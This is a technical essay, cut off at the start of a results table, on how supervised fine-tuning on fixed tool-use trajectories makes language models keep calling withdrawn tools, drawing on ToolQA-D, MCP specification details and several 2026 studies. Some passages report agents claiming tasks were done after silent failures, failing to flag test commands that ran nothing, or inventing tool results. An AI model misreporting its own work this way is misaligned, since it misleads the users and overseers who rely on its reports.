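# Why supervised fine-tuning on fixed tool trajectories can make a model overconfident in outdated tool descriptions

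## Tool calls, tool descriptions and how they go out of date

A large language model produces text and cannot query a database or look up this morning's coffee price on its own. Developers therefore connect it to tools, which are programs that carry out a task when the model writes a request in the right form. The model gets its information about each tool from a tool description, a passage in its prompt that gives the tool's name, purpose and parameters (the values a request has to supply). The request goes to a server, the program that runs the tool and sends back a result. The description can go out of date because whoever runs the server can rename a tool or change its parameters without updating the prompt.

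A model fine-tuned only on recorded calls with correct tool descriptions may keep making the described call after the server has withdrawn it, even when the server's error message names the replacement. *Learning Evolving Tools for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports this behaviour in models trained that way and attributes it to "extreme confidence in the tool usage provided in the prompt". Its evidence is task scores and a reading of failed runs, so "confidence" here describes the models' behaviour rather than a probability they stated.

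### One tool call, step by step

I use an example from Chen and colleagues throughout. The prompt describes a tool, `LoadDB`, which opens a database and takes one parameter, `DBName`. The task is to answer a question about coffee prices.

The model first writes a "thought", reasoning that it needs the database with coffee prices and that the one named "coffee" looks right. It then writes an "action", `LoadDB`, and an "action input", `{"DBName": "coffee"}`. The surrounding software sends the call to the server and pastes the reply into the text as an "observation", in this case a message that the coffee database has loaded, with a list of its columns (date, opening price, closing price and so on). The model then writes a new thought. If the question is how far the price moved on a given day, it might call `FilterDB` to select the rows, `GetValue` to read the prices and `PythonInterpreter`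 to do the arithmetic, then return its answer with `Finish`.

This layout is the ReAct format, short for reasoning and acting. In *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) date the format to 2022 and 2023, when researchers found that a suitable prompt could get a model to use tools without further training.

Each step adds text to the model's input and removes nothing. Chen and colleagues write this as s<sub>t+1</sub> = Cat(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>), where s<sub>t</sub> is the full input at step t, a<sub>t</sub> is the latest thought, call and reply, and Cat joins the two end to end. The starting input, s<sub>0</sub>, contains the task and the tool descriptions, so the descriptions remain in the input for the whole task. If a later reply contradicts a description, the model can see both, and its next call shows which one it followed.

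### Trajectories and fine-tuning

A trajectory is the full record of a task, with the model's thoughts, tool calls and tool replies in order. Trajectories make good training material for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers further train a language model to reproduce example outputs token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). A model trained on trajectories learns to reason, call tools and read replies in the recorded way.

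Prompting alone can produce tool use, but Hu and colleagues give two reasons to train models for it. Long prompts with instructions and demonstrations take time and tokens on every run, and prompted models tended to fail on long tasks. Training puts the skill in the model's weights, which makes it the obvious choice for anyone who wants a cheap model that calls tools reliably. Developers have trained models on recordings of people browsing the web and, in a project called ToolLLM, on calls to thousands of real programming interfaces. Another project, FireAct, substantially improved smaller open models by training them on trajectories that interleave reasoning and action.

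The survey also notes that static training signals often gave models too little practice in exploring and recovering from errors. The relevant case here is SFT on trajectories recorded while the tool descriptions matched the server, or static SFT for short. Chen and colleagues use it as their main point of comparison because, they say, earlier work on tool use had trained models that way.

### What can change on the server

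Suppose the operator of the coffee database replaces `LoadDB` with `InitializeDatabase` and renames the parameter to `DatabaseName`, but the prompt still describes `LoadDB`. The model makes the same call as before, which matches the description exactly, and the server rejects it. The server returns a deprecation error with instructions to use `InitializeDatabase` with `DatabaseName` instead, along with a sample input.

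This deprecation error leaves the model very little to work out, so its repeated calls to `LoadDB` are striking. Chen and colleagues contrast deprecation errors with invocation errors, which a server returns when the tool still exists but the call contains a mistake. In their example, the model writes `LoadDBName` where `DBName` belongs and is told only that some error in the content has blocked the action, so it has to work out the mistake for itself.

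Tool names and parameters often change together, and a parameter's format can change as well as its name. The old `FilterDB` accepts all its conditions in a single string, while one of the changed versions requires each condition as a separate, numbered entry. Response formats change too. In the slides that accompany their paper, Chen and colleagues show a calendar search tool, `RetrieveAgenda`, whose name, parameters and response format all change at once. The name becomes `Fetch_Agenda_Data`, the parameter `keyword` becomes `Query`, a new parameter sets the number of results, and the response changes from one passage of text to several labelled ones.

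In tests on models of the Llama 3 family, Chen and colleagues found that changed parameters hurt accuracy more than changed names, and that changed response formats hurt least. They guess, plausibly, that a familiar name makes a small change in the parameters easy to miss.

A tool can also keep its name and parameters but change what it does. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that is described as searching local files but also searches cloud storage. The old call still works, so the model gets no error message or other hint that the description is wrong.

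*ProbeID*, a study of October 2026, looked for this sort of change by repeatedly calling read-only tools on real servers. Ten servers gave the same results on all three passes. After 24 hours, four tools had changed by more than their ordinary call-to-call variation. Some change is expected (a weather server should return new readings), and a day is a short time to observe a server. The study warns that pinning a tool to a known version does not guarantee that its behavior will stay the same.

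### How descriptions fall behind

The simplest cause of outdated tool descriptions is copying. A developer pastes a tool's documentation into a prompt, perhaps with a few worked examples, and the copy goes out of date when the original changes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the obvious remedy of continuously collecting the latest documentation, but consider it slow and expensive.

Longer written instructions also go out of date. Many agents (models that work through multi-step tasks with tools) now draw on libraries of "skills", documents that explain how to do things like deploy a service or write a certain kind of test. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways these documents go stale into eight types, including moved web addresses, withdrawn functions and new authentication methods. It collects 107 naturally occurring cases from live package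 registries and changelogs. The paper also distinguishes harmless outdated details, such as an old version number in a comment, from those that may break the procedure, such as the same number in an installation command.

Caching can also leave a model with an outdated tool description. Software that fetches a tool list from a server may store it and reuse it for a while to avoid another request. If a tool changes during that time, the model still works from the description that was accurate when the software fetched it.

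In the remaining case, the description is wrong at the source because a programmer changed the tool's code without updating the description. Shi and colleagues describe a setup that makes this easy to do, in which a common Python toolkit can take the tool description automatically from the docstring, the explanatory comment at the top of a function. Programmers write docstrings for other programmers and may not realise that a model will use them to choose its actions. Fetching a fresh copy of the description fixes a stale prompt or cache, but not this error, because the fresh copy contains the same mistake.

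### What the Model Context Protocol provides

Much of this now happens within one standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024. MCP sets out how an application finds a server's tools and calls them. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, calls it the common interface between language-model applications and outside tools. The application, or client, requests the server's tool list. Each entry has a name, an optional description and a schema for the inputs, which the client passes on to the model.

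A client can therefore repeat its request at any time. Model Context Protocol (2026) released a new version of the specification on 28 July 2026, with two mechanisms that relate to what prompts a client to do so.

One is a change notice. The client opens a long-lived connection and lists the kinds of notice it wants, and a server that has declared support for the feature should then notify the client when its tools change. According to Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), the server must not send any kind of notice that the client has not requested, so a client that never subscribes to tool changes receives no notice of them.

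The other is an expiry time. Every tool list must include the number of milliseconds for which the client may treat it as fresh. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) describes this number as a hint, since tools may change before the time runs out. A change notice immediately invalidates the stored copy. The client may also fetch the list early if a call fails unexpectedly because the method is missing or the parameters are invalid, which is almost exactly the `LoadDB` case.

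The specification allows the client to fetch the list again after such an error but does not require it. The official Python toolkit marks every tool list as immediately stale unless the server's developer chooses otherwise, but according to its page on *Caching hints*, clients decide whether to honour the mark. In practice, clients can also be slow to pick up changes. In a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*, users complain that new tools do not appear until they restart the session. This is only one product, and the company may since have fixed the problem.

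The operator of an MCP server can withdraw a tool such as `LoadDB` without notice. The deprecation policy that came with the July release guarantees at least twelve months' notice, but only for features of the protocol itself.

When a call fails, MCP relies on the model to recover. The previous version of the specification, from November 2025, clarified that a server should report invalid inputs as an ordinary tool result so that the model can correct itself (Model Context Protocol, 2025). This works only if the model acts on the error message.

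### How often it happens

Ideally, we would know what share of live calls a model makes from a description that is already wrong. The measurements published in 2026 provide several kinds of indirect evidence about this share.

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced 515 MCP servers through 9,273 published versions. Of the tools in the initial versions, 32.5% had been modified by the latest version and another 22.1% had been deprecated. The deprecations matter more for anyone with an old description in a prompt, because not every modification breaks a call. Rewritten descriptions and added tools were the most common kinds of change in the packages examined.

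The official MCP registry, a public directory of servers, gives a broader but less detailed view. Kraishan took a snapshot of it in August 2026 and compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had more than one. Of these, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network addresses, and 40.6% had made at least one change of meaning or destination without changing any identifier. Any rewording of a description counts towards the second figure, so it is less serious than it sounds. The more serious finding is that the registry holds no tool definitions, so a tool can change completely without any record of it there.

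Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days and found lower rates of change, with 11.9% of entries changing within 30 days and 3.3% changing their description text. The two studies are compatible because Kraishan's percentages leave out every server that has published only one version, and they cover each server's whole history. In Bharti's data, the most active 5% of servers produced 61% of the changes and about three quarters never changed, so a developer's exposure depends a good deal on which servers the application uses. However, the description Bharti tracked is a blurb of at most 100 characters about the server as a whole, not the text about each tool that a model works from.

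Shi and colleagues did examine that text. They extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers written in Python and used a language model, with checks against the model's bias, to compare each description with the code behind it. The two conflicted in 9.93% of the tools, and 35% of the servers had at least one such tool. People labelled 400 of the pairs by hand, and by their labels 96% of the conflicts the method reported were real.

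Shi and colleagues name stale documentation as one of several causes but do not count it separately, so it is unclear how many of those descriptions were once accurate. The most common fault, at 35.4% of the conflicts, was a description that promised more than the code delivers, and some of those promises were probably never true. Staleness is also hard to isolate with a single comparison of text and code. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), a similar study of description quality, lists among its limitations descriptions that were accurate when written but went stale after a later update to the code.

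## How fixed trajectories teach a model to follow the description

The models that Chen and colleagues trained with static SFT kept relying on outdated tool descriptions, most likely because they were trained on tens of thousands of trajectories that contained no deprecation errors.

### What the training loss counts

At each position in a trajectory, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and SFT adjusts the model's weights so that the recorded token becomes more probable. The number that training reduces is the loss:

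L(θ) = −(1/|A|) Σ<sub>i∈A</sub> ln p<sub>θ</sub>(y<sub>i</sub> | y<sub>1</sub>, …, y<sub>i−1</sub>)

Here y<sub>1</sub>, y<sub>2</sub> and so on are the tokens of the whole text, from the prompt to the final answer. θ stands for the model's weights, A is the set of positions that count towards the loss, and |A| is the number of those positions. A token that the model gave probability p adds −ln p nats (units based on the natural logarithm) to the sum. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 nats, 0.5 adds 0.7 and 0.01 adds 4.6.

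The loss usually covers only the model's thoughts, tool calls and answer. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (Du, Kamble and colleagues, 2026), which describes a commercial tool-using model, defines plain SFT as minimising this loss over the model's tokens. *Davinci-Tool* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tools' outputs in the context but leaves them out of the loss. *PRIOR* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also trains on the model's tokens alone. The formula in Chen and colleagues' paper covers the successful trajectory as a whole and does not separate out the tools' replies.

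In the coffee example, the loss covers `LoadDB` and `{"DBName": "coffee"}` but not the message that the database has loaded. That message affects training only through later tokens, some of which depend on it. The model needs the column names in the reply to write its filter, and the prices from `GetValue` to do any arithmetic. Training therefore rewards reading replies for data but not for tool names, because the right name is always in the description.

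### Two rules that fit the data equally well

A model could reproduce these recordings perfectly by following either of two rules. The description rule is to make the call that the description gives. The server rule is to make the call that the server accepts, so the model starts with the description's call and switches if the server's reply names something else.

As long as the description and the server agree, both rules produce `LoadDB` with `DBName`, so their loss is the same and nothing in training favours the server rule. More generally, two policies that give the same probabilities for every history in a dataset have the same loss on it, even if they behave differently elsewhere. The two rules produce different calls only after a reply that contradicts the description, and static data contain no such reply. Given that premise, this part of the argument follows by derivation and needs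 no experiment.

Collecting more recordings of the same kind gives the model no reason to prefer one rule over the other. Yuan and colleagues trained on 30,395 trajectories in which the model called tools under 2,260 different names, whereas Chen and colleagues' benchmark has twelve tools. That variety makes particular calls hard to memorise and so pushes a model towards reading descriptions, which is what a developer wants when new tools arrive. But if every description matches the program behind it, the extra tools only give the model more examples of the description rule working.

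Even the errors in a static recording can strengthen the description rule. Because the server has not changed, recovering from an invocation error, such as the one for `LoadDBName`, means rereading the description and copying it more carefully. A model trained on many such recoveries learns that an error means it strayed from the description, so after a deprecation error it goes back to `LoadDB`.

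Given this tie, which rule a model ends up with depends on what it learned before fine-tuning and on which rule its network picks up more easily. Chen and colleagues write that, without a changing environment, the model "tends to lazily focus" on the tools in the prompt. Copying a name from a fixed place near the top of the prompt looks easier than checking every reply for a replacement, but this is a conjecture that their experiments do not test directly.

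This argument explains why static SFT fails to teach a model to heed deprecation errors, but not why it should weaken a model that already heeded them. Such weakening does seem to happen. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that their untuned model lost much less accuracy than the fine-tuned one when the server redirected it to another tool. Du and colleagues argue that SFT degrades existing abilities mainly because the text in its data usually comes from an outside expert, so training pulls the model towards a distribution far from its own. This explanation fits Chen and colleagues' case poorly, because they trained each static model on runs that the same base model had produced. A simpler possibility is that training raises the probability of the described call in every context it covers, and that this increase extends to contexts it does not cover, such as those following a deprecation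 error.

### A toy calculation

Now suppose that some trajectories do contain deprecation errors. Let r be the share of training steps in which the model has to write its next call just after one. In all other steps the two rules coincide. After the error, the recording continues with `InitializeDatabase`, and a model that copies descriptions gives that call a probability of, say, 0.01. If the whole call counts as one prediction, the copying model's average loss exceeds that of a model that always gets the call right by

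ΔL = r × (−ln 0.01) ≈ 4.6r nats per step.

When one step in ten follows a deprecation error, the copying model's loss is higher by 0.46 nats per step. At one in a thousand the increase is 0.0046, and when r is zero there is no increase. The value 0.01 is arbitrary (0.001 would give 6.9r), but the extra loss is proportional to r whichever value is used, so it is always zero on static data.

The average of 0.0046 nats is small, but each correction behind it is strong. In an ordinary language model, a training example pushes up the score of the correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. At p = 0.01 the push is 99% of its maximum, while on steps the model already gets right it is close to zero. Yuan and colleagues' trajectories contain 190,410 tool calls. If one call in a thousand followed a deprecation error, the data would hold about 190 of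 these strong corrections. Whether 190 would be enough depends on how well the model generalises from them to tools it has never seen change, which this calculation does not measure.

### Why the data are the cause, and where the loss matters

The fault lies in the fixed data rather than the loss, because models trained with the same loss on trajectories that contain deprecation errors do adapt. Chen and colleagues trained their adaptive models with the same loss and settings as their static ones and changed only the server that produced the trajectories. Lv and colleagues also used SFT, and their model handled redirected tools better after they added altered replies and corrected calls to its training data.

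The form of the loss still affects how quickly a model learns from rare corrections. Du and colleagues trained Palmyra x6 with a variant that multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model already gives that token. This concentrates training on tokens the model is fairly confident about and gives less weight to noise, but also to the correction in the toy example. The extra loss falls from 4.6r to 0.046r, and the push towards the right call shrinks by the same factor of 100.

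The second term in Du and colleagues' loss penalizes the model for drifting from a frozen copy of the base model, which could in principle protect whatever the base model had learned about error messages. However, they compute this penalty on the tokens of the training trajectories. If no trajectory contains a deprecation error, the penalty never directly measures what the model would do after one. It may still help by keeping the weights close to their starting point. These points follow from the formula, and Du and colleagues did not measure them.

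### How success filters remove recoveries

Developers have good reasons to record clean runs. A failed run has no verified answer, and a model trained on bad calls learns to make them. Yuan and colleagues therefore keep a trajectory only if a program confirms that it reached the requested result.

A filter that checks only the final result would still keep a run in which the model hit an error, corrected itself and finished the task. Du and colleagues use a stricter filter, which abandons a run after more than three calls that return errors, more than three identical repeated calls or more than four calls in a row to the same tool. This is a sensible way to avoid evaluating runs that are making no progress, but it also excludes runs in which the model would have worked out a new parameter format after a fourth failed call.

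*PALADIN* (2025), which describes a method for training models to recover from tool failures, states as a premise that existing training produces brittle models because it ignores events such as timeouts and interface errors. Success filtering cannot be the full explanation, because Chen and colleagues kept only successful runs for their adaptive models too. When all of a server's tools have changed, a run can succeed only by getting past the deprecation errors, so the filter keeps the recoveries. An unchanged server produces no deprecation errors, so r would be zero even without a filter.

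Adding failed runs back into the training data is not enough either. *LEAF* (2026), a study of robots, fine-tuned two control models on a mixture of successful and failed runs, labeled each run by its outcome, and then asked the models for success at test time. The results suggested that the models learned little from the failures. With a fixed training budget, the failed runs also replaced successful ones. A failed run may show a model what problems look like, but it contains no example of recovering from them.

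The steps from an error to its correction are useful training data, and developers can keep them without training the model to make the error. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026) excludes failed calls from the loss but keeps them and their error messages in the context, and the later recovery counts fully towards the loss. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026) does the same for agents that analyse satellite and aerial images, and reports consistent improvements in models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

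Withdrawn tools complicate this method slightly. The model's first call to `LoadDB` fails, but it was not a mistake, because the model had only the description to rely on. A developer might reasonably keep that call in the loss and leave out only the repeated calls.

### States the model never saw in training

A model that learns by imitation trains on situations its teacher encountered. A mistake may lead it into a situation the teacher never encountered, where its training gives little guidance and another mistake becomes more likely.

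Ross, Gordon and Bagnell give the standard analysis of this problem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011). Suppose a task takes T steps, each mistake adds a penalty of at most 1, and the learner errs with probability ε in the situations the teacher visits. The learner's expected total penalty then exceeds the teacher's by at most T²ε.

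The T² comes from summing the worst case over all steps. The chance that the first mistake falls on step t is at most ε. If the learner never recovers, it gets step t and every later step wrong, which makes T − t + 1 mistakes. Multiplying by ε and summing over all steps gives εT(T + 1)/2, which is at most T²ε. For a ten-step task with a 1% error rate, the sum is 0.55 expected mistakes, compared with 0.1 if each mistake affected only its own step.

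The same paper's remedy is to let the learner act, have the teacher supply the right action in each situation the learner reaches, and add these examples to the training data. If a single mistake is easy to recover from, the extra loss then grows roughly in proportion to T rather than T².

The bound describes the worst case, and pretraining on a great deal of text, including error messages, often gives a language model some basis for responding to situations its fine-tuning left out. *LEAF* gives an example of the problem in practice. After fine-tuning on successful runs alone, its robots performed only about as well on the tasks they had trained on as on new ones, or moderately better. In the failures the researchers inspected, the robots first deviated slightly, then tried and failed to recover. These results concern robot movements, and tool calls may behave differently.

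A withdrawn tool is in one respect worse than the situation in the theorem, where a good imitator seldom reaches unfamiliar situations because ε is small. With a withdrawn tool, the server rejects the call even when the model writes exactly what its teacher would have written. The model therefore always faces an unfamiliar situation at its first call to a changed tool, and a low ε guarantees nothing from then on. A model could score perfectly on held-out static trajectories and still fail every task on the changed server.

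### Copying the call that has just failed

Language models tend to repeat text that is already in their input. When the model in the coffee example chooses its second call, its input contains the description of `LoadDB`, its own failed call and an error message that begins with the name `LoadDB`. Chen and colleagues' prompts also include three worked examples written for the old set of tools.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured how much more likely a model is to repeat a call after it fails. The study tested six small models from four families, with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, in a simulated office with twelve tools. For each test case, it specified a faulty call, such as one with a missing argument or a misspelled tool name, and compared the probability that the model would make that call before the attempt and after the call and its error message were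 in the context.

The probability of the failed call rose in all six models. Among four candidate calls (the failed one, the correct one and two other wrong ones), the failed call's share rose from 0.06 to 0.54 on average. When the models always chose the most likely next token, they reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, up from none before the failure. This rate varied widely between models, and two of the six never reproduced the call exactly.

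To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the runtime had recorded the call. The wording of the call accounted for 83% of the effect, and reporting the failure made little difference in either direction. A longer error message that included the tool's correct form and a hint did not measurably reduce repetition. Quoting the failed call in the error message increased repetition by 0.71 nats, and a second identical failure increased it by a further 3.33 nats.

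These results help explain the repeated calls to `LoadDB`, but they do not transfer directly. Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned models have 7 and 8 billion parameters, and Gumaan found that larger models copied less than smaller ones in the same family. A line fitted through the six models reaches zero copying at 37.6 billion parameters, but Gumaan warns against relying on that figure because leaving out one model at a time moves it between 20 and 79 billion. The errors were also ordinary faulty calls, and none involved a withdrawn tool.

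Large commercial models also repeat tool calls. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), Gemini-3-Flash called the same tool more than once with identical arguments in 30–45% of tasks on two question-answering benchmarks when it planned one step at a time. When it planned further ahead, the rate fell to 1.9% on one benchmark and 5.9% on the other. Repeated calls aren't always errors. According to the labelling instructions in *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work in a command line, a repeated command may be a check, or a retry after something has changed.

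None of these models had gone through the kind of static SFT that Chen and colleagues used, so copying alone cannot explain why a statically trained model loses more performance than an untuned one when the tools change. But copying can add to the effect. In a static recording, any call that worked earlier in the task will work again in the same form, so training on such recordings does nothing to discourage copying the form of earlier calls.

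### The open-loop hypothesis

Lv and colleagues propose that static SFT changes how a model treats replies in general. In clean demonstrations, every reply confirms that the last action worked. They suggest that a model trained on these demonstrations learns to treat any reply as confirmation and carries on with its original plan. They call this "open-loop", a term from control engineering for a system that runs through its programme without checking the result, like a toaster on a timer, whereas a closed-loop system such as a thermostat measures the result of its actions and adjusts.

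They explicitly present this as a hypothesis. It came from their case studies, in which the fine-tuned model often treated a redirection to another tool as a success, invented a result and moved on to the next step. The hypothesis fits those cases well, but they aren't an independent test of it because it was based on them.

Training on fixed trajectories is unlikely to make the model stop using replies altogether, because the model cannot reproduce a recorded `FilterDB` call without taking the column names from the previous reply. Yuan and colleagues compared runs from before and after SFT on tasks that their model had newly learned to solve. On one benchmark, the fine-tuned model's calls depended more strongly on the outputs of earlier tools, although it had trained only on verified successes. This evidence is consistent with a narrower hypothesis, that the model still takes values from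 replies but no longer treats a reply as a reason to change its plan.

The hypothesis also predicts a slightly different failure from the one in the coffee example. A model that treated the deprecation error as a success would go on to `FilterDB` instead of calling `LoadDB` again. A repeated `LoadDB` call suggests that the model registered that the database had not loaded and still relied on the description, or that it copied its last call. Chen and colleagues' tests do not separate these possibilities cleanly, because they changed nearly every tool at once. A model that went from `LoadDB` to `FilterDB` to `GetValue` regardless of the errors would get one deprecation error after another, and its count of withdrawn calls could be similar to that of a model that kept repeating `LoadDB`.

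### What studies of model internals can add

Behaviour alone may not be enough to choose between these explanations. Two 2026 studies of tool calls take a more direct approach and look at the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, studied how a model decides whether to call a tool, using pairs of prompts that differed in a single verb. Qwen3-8B called a tool when asked to "write" a function and answered in text when asked to "discuss" it. They computed a vector from the average difference between the model's activations in the two cases. When they added this vector on held-out "discuss" prompts, the model called a tool every time, and when they subtracted it on "write" prompts, the calls stopped. The effect was weaker in longer tasks with many tools, where subtracting the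 vector suppressed 36.7% of calls and adding it produced a call in 70% of the turns that would otherwise have been text.

Gong and colleagues also found that the part of the prompt that sets out the format for tool calls creates a strong default to call a tool, and that verbs such as "discuss" suppress it. Trust in a description might work in a similar way, with the described name as the default and the deprecation error as the signal that should suppress it. Static SFT would then strengthen the default without giving the model practice in responding to the error. This analogy is speculative, because they studied whether the model makes a call, not how it responds to an error.

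*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) is more relevant because it examines which tool a model chooses. It cites earlier findings that fine-tuning can strengthen mechanisms a base model already has, with only limited internal changes, but it leaves open which stage of training builds the tool-use mechanism. A direct test would compare the same model before and after static SFT. It would trace whether, just after a deprecation error, the replacement tool's name reaches the point where the model chooses its next call. If the name reached that point but the model still chose the described tool, the problem would be misplaced trust in the description. If the name never reached it, Lv and colleagues' hypothesis would be more plausible.

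## Testing with a description that no longer matches the server

To test whether a model trusts an outdated description, a tester describes one set of tools in the prompt and connects the model to a server that runs another. Chen and colleagues built the benchmark ToolQA-D for this purpose. *The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) names it as the only earlier benchmark to deal explicitly with changing tools. Several of its design choices affect what its scores mean, and later studies have made some of those choices differently.

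### How ToolQA-D works

ToolQA-D adapts an older question set, ToolQA, whose questions a model can answer only by looking something up. The questions draw on seven datasets: coffee prices, flights, Airbnb listings, Yelp's business data, a personal agenda, a network of computer scientists and their papers (DBLP), and the text of machine-learning papers (SciREX). The test set has 700 Easy questions and 730 Hard ones. The model has twelve tools for loading and filtering databases, looking up entries in the DBLP network, searching text, running SQL or Python code, and returning the final answer.

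Chen and colleagues deliberately chose a small set of twelve tools, which is very few by the standards of the field. Larger benchmarks often call real services through an outside marketplace, so a tester cannot change the tools. ToolQA's tools can be modified, and there are few enough to change every one. A run succeeds if its final answer is right, regardless of which calls led to it. A benchmark that checks for a fixed sequence of calls would need a new answer key each time a tester renamed a tool.

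The prompt always describes the original tools, including `LoadDB`. One version of the server still runs those tools. GPT-4 produced two other versions by rewriting the tools' names, parameters and response formats. Both change every tool except `Finish`. `LoadDB` becomes `InitializeDatabase` in one and `Init_DB` in the other, so the three servers can be identified by their names for this tool.

ToolEVO, the training method that Chen and colleagues propose, collects its trajectories on one of the two changed servers, `InitializeDatabase`, so testing a ToolEVO model there shows how well it handles changes it has trained on. No model trained on the other, `Init_DB`, so testing there shows whether the skill carries over to new changes. Both servers are new to a model with static SFT or no extra training.

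The two sets of changes are more alike than Chen and colleagues suggest by calling them "completely different". Both servers rename the parameter of `LoadDB` to `DatabaseName`, split the conditions of `FilterDB` into numbered entries, and reject Python code that doesn't open with a set sentence ("The Python code is as follows:" on one, "This is the Python code:" on the other). The `Init_DB` server uses names that are new to a ToolEVO model, but the model has already seen changes in much the same style.

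Li and colleagues argue more broadly that changing the surface of each tool poorly imitates how software evolves. When a real shop adds payment by instalments, it needs new records, new eligibility rules and new checkout tools that fit together. Li and colleagues therefore represent a service as a graph of its data and tools, and edit the graph so that each change spreads to everything that depends on it. This produced 200 linked versions of an online shop and 20 of an airline booking service.

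ToolQA-D replaces tools one for one, so the model's original plan still works once it has the new names and formats. That makes a failure easier to interpret, because the model doesn't need to replan. But ToolQA-D leaves out cases in which one tool becomes two or disappears without a replacement.

### How much the error message gives away

The deprecation errors on the changed servers are as helpful as the one in the coffee example. The error for `PythonInterpreter` includes sample code with the required opening sentence. Models would probably score lower than they do on ToolQA-D if the errors were terser.

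Many services return no error when they receive a parameter they do not recognise. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which four of five production endpoints silently ignored such a parameter. The paper's own test reproduces this with a small calendar, a task list and a mail client. In one case, the calendar's `attendees` field is renamed `guests`. If an agent still writes `attendees`, the calendar accepts the request, ignores the names and stores an event with no participants. When full documentation was available, agents with outdated experience told the user that the task was done in 347 of their 348 failed runs.

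An error can also fail to reach the model. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), the coding agent Claude Code received a file of project instructions with an outdated test command, which pointed to a folder that no longer existed. The command ran no tests and exited with an error. But the agent always piped the output through a second command that shortened it, and the second command succeeded, so the shell reported success. In 64 of the 80 runs with the outdated command, at least one such call ran no tests, and Claude Code flagged none of these calls as errors. Runs with the model Sonnet took 7.8 tool calls, compared with 5.8 when the instruction was correct, a modest difference that the paper reports as exploratory.

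These cases need different scoring. On ToolQA-D, a tester can detect the failure from a wrong final answer. An agent that books a meeting gives no answer to check, so Xu and colleagues examine what the calendar stored. A tester who relied on the agent's closing message would miss almost every failure.

### Warnings and old examples in the prompt

Chen and colleagues write that their prompt deliberately gives no indication that the tool descriptions may be out of date. However, the prompt they print does tell the model what to do "when you discover that a tool has been deprecated". Once a call to the new tool succeeds, the model should use a special tool, `UpdateTool`, to add a description of the new tool to the prompt. The scores therefore come from models that had a small reminder that tools can be withdrawn. Every model in the comparison received the same prompt, so the reminder does not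 favour any of them at test time. During static SFT, the models saw this instruction but never had a reason to follow it.

A more explicit warning might help less than expected. In tests by Xu and colleagues, an agent first completes a task on one version of a service and then does a similar task on another version. Agents with outdated experience succeeded in 46% of tasks when they could find the full documentation with one search. Adding a version number to every tool description and a dated notice of the update to the request raised this only to 50%.

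The position of a warning mattered much more. An instruction to check the documentation before writing lowered success to 29% when it was in the system prompt, the general instructions at the top of the conversation. Agents followed it on the first task but ignored it on the second in 96% of runs. Placing the same instruction next to the second request raised success to 99%, but made almost no difference when the documentation left out the relevant fact (25% success with the instruction, 23% without). Results from tests with a warning are therefore hard to interpret unless the tester reports where the warning appeared and what the model could find by following it.

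The three worked examples in the ToolQA-D prompt are as outdated as the descriptions. When a model calls `LoadDB`, it may be following the description or copying an example, and the benchmark results don't show which. Xu and colleagues tested agents on tasks where the tool definition listed the current fields or values, but the conversation contained the agent's own successful call in the old form. Agents succeeded in only 49% of these tasks, while agents without the earlier call nearly always succeeded, so an old example can evidently outweigh a correct description.

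Success after a change also fell as the number of earlier tasks in the conversation rose, from 46% with one to 33% with three and 26% with ten. The agent had completed these tasks itself, so the figures do not transfer directly to the three researcher-written examples in ToolQA-D, but they suggest that those examples also make a model more likely to keep using the old tools.

Xu and colleagues found that histories written by researchers can also make a model look more robust than it is. When they replaced the agent's own earlier task with a hand-written one that ended by checking the stored result, success after a change rose from 46% to 88%. The agents had copied the check along with the call. When the hand-written history left out the check, the success rate was 58%.

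A tester could separate these influences by updating only the description or only the examples. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) takes a similar approach. One of its tests adds old examples to a tool's description, and a separate test renames the tool's parameters.

### Two trainings that differ in the server

To isolate the effect of the server, Chen and colleagues trained matched pairs of models, one from Llama3-8B and one from Qwen2-7B. Each model generated its own training data with the same search procedure, which explored 20 trees of possible runs for every question. The researchers then randomly picked up to four runs per question that had reached the right answer. Both models in a pair used the same batch size, learning rate and number of passes through the data (eight).

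The runs for the static models came from the unchanged server, and those for the ToolEVO models came from the `InitializeDatabase` server. Llama3-8B produced 35,830 successful trajectories on the unchanged server and 27,823 on the changed one, and Qwen2-7B produced 37,985 and 32,034. Static SFT therefore had more data, so a shortage of examples cannot explain its results.

The comparison also includes each model's Instruct release, which its developer had trained to follow instructions but which had no training on ToolQA-D. I call these the untuned models. They are a slightly imperfect baseline because the paper names the starting points for fine-tuning only as Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B, which may mean the plain pretrained releases. If so, the untuned models are closely related to the models that were fine-tuned, but not identical to them.

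### Scores on the three servers

The table below gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the seven datasets. The figures in brackets are retention, which is a model's score on a changed server divided by its score on the unchanged server. For example, Llama3-8B with static SFT has a retention of 37.2 / 70.2, or 53%, on Easy questions with the `InitializeDatabase` server.

| Model | Easy, unchanged | Easy, `InitializeDatabase` | Easy, `Init_DB` | Hard, unchanged | Hard, `InitializeDatabase` | Hard, `Init_DB` |
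|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
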